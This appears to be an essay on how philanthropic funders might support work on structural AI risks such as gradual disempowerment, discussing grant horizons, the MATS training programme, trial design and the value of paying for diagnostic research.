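The California Endowment could commit to 14 communities for ten years because the causes of poor health there were unlikely to change quickly. A ten-year AI plan written in 2016 would have been six years old when ChatGPT appeared. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, admits in its letter that on some level he kept expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people who thought powerful AI would come soon had predicted events much better than he had.

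Organisations still need time to grow. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. MATS now trains groups of about 100 and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. One-year grants with no prospect of renewal might have ended it. A funder can promise an organisation several years of money and still revise its own strategy every few months. Berger doubts that even this kind of patience will be as effective once AI speeds up.

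Local trials are less useful when the problem is global. Researchers were able to test the Communities That Care model in 24 towns because a coalition in one town had little effect on drinking in another. A country that limits automation may lose business to one that doesn't, so a rule could work well in a trial and still fail under competition. Trials can still test parts of a remedy. A government could, for example, give officials in randomly chosen benefits offices more time per case and see whether they correct more of an automated system's mistakes.

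Ford and MacKenzie Scott gave large, flexible grants to organisations with years of accounts and results. Few groups working on gradual disempowerment have such a record, since the paper that set out the idea appeared in January 2025. EA Funds expects most of its early grants to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest. This favours many small first grants with few restrictions. A group that does well can then receive much more, but the funder has to decide beforehand how it will judge progress, because any effect on the risk itself may take years to appear.

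### Paying for diagnosis alone

The nature of structural risk is itself in dispute, whereas funders of homelessness programmes can disagree about causes and still count people on the street. *New 80k problem profile* lists as an open question how much extreme concentration of power would come from deliberate power grabs and how much from gradual disempowerment. A funder worried about power grabs might fund safeguards against a coup, while one worried about gradual disempowerment might fund efforts to secure a right to human review. 80,000 Hours guesses that research to understand gradual disempowerment is probably the best way to help for now.

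A calculation, again with invented figures, shows why research could be worth the money. A funder has $20 million and two approaches, each equally likely to be the better one. The better approach does 3 units of good per million dollars and the worse does 1. Choosing blindly yields 40 units on average. Suppose a $1 million study would pick the better approach four times out of five. The remaining $19 million would do an average of 2.6 units of good per million, or about 49 in total.

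The gain depends on how often the funder acts on the study's answer. If it does so only one time in five and otherwise chooses blindly, the total is just over 40, which barely covers the cost of the study. Given the foundations that learned about systems change and kept making the same grants, one in five may not be too pessimistic.

Research has already changed some priorities in this field. Forethought reports that 80,000 Hours described Forethought's work as one of the main influences on a new ranking of problems, which puts extreme power concentration second. The advice has changed, but this account of Forethought's influence comes from Forethought itself, and a new ranking doesn't redirect funding by itself.

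According to Coefficient's letter, the gap between a good theoretical paper and a funding plan "is large". Several of Coefficient's longest-serving staff on broad AI strategy left in 2025, and Berger wants more researchers who can turn outside work into grants. Paying for more papers without hiring such people would probably leave much of the research unused.

Diagnosing a system can also become a way to put off choosing what to fund. RE-AMP's members spent about a year on their map, an acceptable delay when coal plants took years to build. AI capabilities could change greatly within a year. A funder could give researchers nine months to say which of two grants looks better and why. It could also decide at the start how to divide the money if the researchers still disagree.
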